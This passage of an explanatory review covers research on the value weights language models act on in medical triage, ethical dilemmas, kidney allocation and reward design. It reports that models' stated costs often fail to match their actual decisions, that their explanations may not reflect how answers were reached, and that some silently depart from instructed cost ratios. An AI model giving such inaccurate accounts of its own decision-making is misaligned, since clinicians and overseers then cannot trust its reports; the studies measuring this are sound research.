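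The change of weights may not fully explain GPT-5-mini's improvement. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms, and here the number of false alarms did not increase. Perhaps no patients without emergencies happened to have probabilities between the old threshold and the new one. Or perhaps the instruction to minimise expected cost made the model's decisions follow its probabilities more closely, whatever the cost ratio.

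### Two patients behind the percentages

The 64 emergencies are versions of only two patients. One is a 36-year-old whose asthma attack has lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each case twice, with and without test results, and made 16 versions of each. They also tried ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, which the main analysis leaves out:

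| Emergency | Versions | Missed by ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The service missed 52% of the emergencies in the first two rows and 17% of those in all three. Most of the emergencies it missed involved one asthma patient. Any confidence interval that treats the 64 versions as independent is far too narrow, because a model that misjudges the asthma attack once will probably misjudge it in most of the other versions.

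The same problem affects the later study. An AUC of 0.99 shows that a model ranked these two patients above patients with 16 other conditions, but the model might do worse with a different pair of emergencies. If stating a cost ratio raised the number of versions detected from the service's 31 to about 46, the whole gain could have come from the asthma patient.

Yamin and colleagues' broader second analysis covers 1,248 versions of 39 conditions, with 20 of the conditions counted as emergencies. At high reasoning, the AUCs were 0.88 to 0.94. Stating a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised GPT-5-mini's detection by about 30% and slightly increased false alarms. But 14 of the 20 conditions are borderline, such as a swollen calf after a long flight, which may be a blood clot. For these, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted advice to go to the emergency room or to see a doctor within 48 hours, so a model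 could be counted as missing an emergency when it gave advice that the original doctors considered acceptable.

ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that the asthma failures came from underestimating the danger rather than from reluctance to send people to hospital. It repeatedly told the patient that being able to speak in full sentences was reassuring and that the attack didn't appear immediately life-threatening. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

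The ratios that Yamin and colleagues recovered by comparing each model's decisions with its own probabilities also fit this reading. Every default ratio gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary visits. Suppose a model weights a missed emergency 4 times as heavily as an unnecessary visit, so it refers patients whose risk is 20% or more. If it estimates the asthma patient's risk at 15%, it will not refer them, and an observer who knows only the outcome may think it gives too little weight to missed emergencies. Raising the ratio to 10:1 would lower the threshold to about 9% and correct this decision, even though the error was in the risk estimate. The model would then also refer every other patient with an estimated risk between 9% and 20%, including those whose risk it had estimated correctly.

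### Whether the question caused the failures

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the format of the test explains the triage failures Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health. The model had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. A worried patient who messages a chatbot imposes none of these rules.

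They gave five models an asthma case of their own 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The four lettered options may have contributed to the difference. None of them was to see a doctor the same day, so a model that would have advised this had to choose something more or less urgent.

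The effect was much smaller across all 17 of their cases, with accuracy of 70.1% for patient-style messages and 63.6% for the exam format. Its direction also varied. With the original study's exact wording, GPT-5.2 recommended hospital for both emergency patients in every version, while Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the asthma patient in only 7 of 16. Removing parts of the format improved some models' answers and worsened others'. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they had two of the five models grade the free-text answers.

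Their result makes it harder to say what weights ChatGPT Health had. Yamin and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, so some of the difference between their results and the service's could come from having two options instead of four. People's stated weights also change with the format of a question, so the finding doesn't show that models have no weights. But a hospital that wants to know how a chatbot will respond to its patients should test it on messages like the ones they will send.

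### Telling a model what the errors cost

If models reliably followed stated weights, their default weights would matter less. Yamin and colleagues gave models seven weight ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and inferred the ratio each model acted on. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on followed the instructions closely across most of that range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely changed their thresholds. The two Claude models adjusted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

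Suppose a clinic asks for a ratio of 100:1, which means referring anyone with a risk above about 1%, but the model responds too weakly and acts as if the ratio were 20:1. It will then advise patients with risks between 1% and about 5% to stay at home, and its answers will not show that it has departed from the instruction. The models followed the instruction about as well when given the threshold itself as when given the ratio.

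The clinic could instead take the model's probability and apply the threshold in separate software. As with the X-ray models, this makes the weights easy to change, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed. For example, a clinic with a ratio of 5:1 should refer patients whose true risk is above 17%. If the model gives patients with a true risk of 17% a probability of 40%, the clinic should set the threshold at 40%.

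The researchers point out that the clinic could also convert this threshold into a ratio and put it in the prompt. A 40% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 1.5:1, not the clinic's real ratio of 5:1, so the clinic should record the real ratio separately in case someone later recalibrates or replaces the model.

Asking the model what weights it uses is no substitute for testing it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered four diagnosis tasks, such as detecting diabetes. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* reports how often each model's decisions matched the costs it said it would use, and how often they matched the costs inferred from its behaviour:

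| Model | Match with the costs it reported | Match with the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to these decisions. Even so, anyone relying on GPT-5's own account at minimal reasoning would have been wrong about three in four decisions. Stated costs were also less effective in these tasks than in the triage study. They usually moved the models towards the requested ratio but moved them away from it in some settings, including an eighth of GPT-5's settings at high reasoning.

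When the researchers gave the models the correct probability for each patient, the models deferred fewer decisions, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. This was surprising because, in decision theory, better information about the risk shouldn't change how bad each error is. The researchers could predict the benefit of the correct probabilities only after allowing for this change in the implied value weights. A hospital that adds a better risk estimate to a model's prompt may therefore change the value weights by accident, and should measure them again.

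### One answer where doctors disagree

A cost ratio covers two kinds of error, but many medical decisions involve values that are harder to put on a single scale. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) studies four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Its test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 dilemmas with two reasonable options each. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

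A language model drafted the dilemmas, and doctors rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Twenty-five US physicians then answered each of the final 50 once, and 12 language models answered each one ten times.

To estimate a decision-maker's weights, Chandak and colleagues scored each option 1 on every value it promotes, −1 on every value it violates and 0 on the rest. Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the second does the reverse. The options differ by 2 on autonomy and −2 on beneficence. If a model's weights are 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for beneficence, the log-odds of choosing the first option are

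2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1,

so the model should choose it about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the weights that best explained all 50 choices and converted them into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion exaggerates differences. In this example autonomy has 2.7 times the weight of beneficence, but its share would be 6.7 times as large.

Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range of the individual physicians, measured by distance from the physicians' combined profile. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6–13%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

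A model can fall within that range fairly easily, because each physician's profile rests on 50 single answers, and random variation in those answers widens the range. The profiles also depend on the scores given to the options. When other physicians rescored the options, the models closest to and furthest from the physicians stayed much the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The finding that four models give autonomy unusually little weight is therefore more reliable than any single model's ranking of the four values.

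The models' answers also varied far less than the physicians' did. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. In 82% of the dilemmas, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent where the physicians were split. The model usually discussed values on both sides in its written explanation before recommending the same option again, so a reader could easily think the decision was closer than it was.

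Suppose 10,000 patients face a dilemma on which doctors split 55 to 45. About 4,500 will get the less popular recommendation if each sees a different doctor, but probably none will if they all ask the same model. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so the loss of variety comes from wide use of one model rather than from similarity between models.

It is less clear how much is lost. A patient benefits from a doctor's unusual priorities only if the patient shares them. Variety helps patients who can choose their doctor or get a second opinion, and it keeps one mistaken set of weights from affecting everyone. Chandak and colleagues suggest that several models could advise on the same case, but someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers. A single model that reliably adopted each patient's weights might serve patients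 better than either arrangement. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models can do this, and the uneven response to stated cost ratios suggests that it can't be taken for granted.

### Responsibility and scarce kidneys

On some questions, models agree with one another and disagree with most people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that may have contributed to the illness. The paper compares the answers of 12 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, with those of people in an earlier study.

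When asked whether such a patient was responsible for the behaviour, the models' average rating was almost the same as people's (4.43 against 4.42 out of 5). Their choices were very different:

| | Gives the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most of the models' other answers were to choose at random. The models also rated deciding on the basis of behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7). Most of the models that had rated the patient highly responsible mentioned this in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but then set it aside in favour of equal treatment.

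The two patients were otherwise identical, so any positive weight on responsibility should have decided the case. The models' random choices imply that they gave responsibility no weight, or that a concern for equal treatment cancelled it out. With this design, people's answers show that many give responsibility some weight, but not whether they would still do so if the other patient were slightly less ill.

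Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that people are right and the models wrong. Official policy can differ from popular opinion. The US score for donor lungs, for example, gives no points for having avoided harmful habits. A hospital bound by similar rules might prefer the models' answers to the public's. It would still need to know that the two differ, because if a model's output describes a patient as responsible, a doctor might expect its recommendation to reflect that.

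### Choices that depend on the order of the options

A weight inferred from a model's choices means little if those choices depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, checked for this in a problem that hospitals face. Opening a minor injuries unit for more hours a week shortens waits in the emergency department but uses more staff. They told language models to act as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, and to choose between pairs of plans described by average wait and weekly opening hours. They showed each pair in both orders.

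The smaller of two Qwen models mostly chose whichever plan came first. A formula that used only the order of the plans predicted 85–90% of its choices, and adding the waits and opening hours barely improved the predictions. In ten further comparisons, one plan was better on both measures, with shorter waits and fewer opening hours. The model sometimes chose the worse plan, but only when it came first.

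The larger model always chose the better plan in those ten comparisons, but when there was a real trade-off, it chose the first plan 69–82% of the time (50% would show no effect of order). The waits and opening hours clearly helped to predict its choices only in the patient and operations roles. In the operations role, the weights implied that shortening the average wait by a minute was worth about 7.5 more opening hours a week, though the data were consistent with about 6 to 17 hours.

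Boresta and colleagues used small models with reasoning turned off. Stronger models may be less sensitive to the order of options, but checking for order effects is easy enough to do anyway. Chandak and colleagues randomised the order of their options. In the triage study, the prompts listed "yes" before "no", so any tendency to favour the first option would have looked like greater concern about missed emergencies.

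Boresta and colleagues also had a Qwen model play three roles at an outpatient clinic and rate the importance of patients' waits, staff idle time and overtime. At first, in all 12 comparisons, each role gave its own main concern more relative weight than the other roles did. The three roles then saw one another's scores and revised their own over three rounds. Afterwards, this difference was clear in only three comparisons and had reversed in six. When the roles exchanged arguments as well as scores, only one clear difference remained. Arithmetically moving the scores part of the way towards the group mean preserved all 12 differences.

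A hospital that used such a discussion to represent its patients and staff could lose the disagreement it wanted to capture. The roles also weren't based on real patients or staff. In the heart transplant study, by contrast, language models that predicted people's choices nearly as well as fitted weights did used those people's own answers.

### Whether a model has values in general

The weights so far each apply to one kind of decision. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether a single utility function could explain a language model's choices across very different parts of life. Models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. A single function fitted each model's choices well, and the fit was better for larger models. The paper concludes that models develop value systems as they get larger, and proposes methods for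 measuring and changing them.

The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, from the group behind the research, presents this as a challenge to the view that models only reflect biases in their training data. Consistency alone can't settle that question, because a model that learned consistent biases from its training data would also make consistent choices.

In contrast to this approach, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* studied actions with uncertain results and found that weights inferred from those actions described a model's behaviour much better than the cost ratios the model stated. It did not compare the inferred weights with Mazeika and colleagues' utilities, so it doesn't directly refute their approach. But the default ratios in the triage study changed with the level of reasoning, even within one model. A utility function fitted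 to choices about horses and poverty would be a poor guide to a triage decision unless someone had tested it on triage.

### When a language model writes the weights

Language models can also write the weights for other systems. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues described in 2023, used GPT-4 to design rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 was given a description of the task and the simulator's code, and wrote several reward functions, including the weight on each part. Eureka trained a robot with each function, scored the results, and gave GPT-4 a summary so that it could write better versions. After several rounds, the robots outperformed those trained on rewards written by human experts in 83% of 29 tasks.

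People had chosen the measure of success for each task, such as how fast a robot ran or whether a robotic hand had turned an object to the right position. Eureka used that measure to choose among its reward functions, and the researchers used it again to compare Eureka with the experts. The result shows that GPT-4, with many automated trials, was better than the experts at finding rewards that achieve a goal someone else had chosen. That is useful because Booth and colleagues found that experts often design rewards badly, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is better at choosing goals.

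The same research shows that a score can leave out qualities people value. A person commented on how a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward in response. The humanoid then ran more slowly but more steadily. Most people who saw both versions preferred the slower one, although it did worse on the original measure.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, left more of the process to a language model by having it derive the measures of success from a written description of the system and its objective. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better. This saves work when the description covers everything that matters, but otherwise leaves the model to decide what else should count.

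Suppose one reward function leads a delivery robot to carry 60 parcels an hour and bump into three people a day, and another leads it to carry 50 parcels an hour and bump into nobody. If the score counts only parcels, an automated search will keep the first and score higher than an expert who wrote the second. Whether the first is better depends on how many parcels it is worth giving up to avoid a collision, and a language model that writes the score sets that number, even if nobody asked it to.
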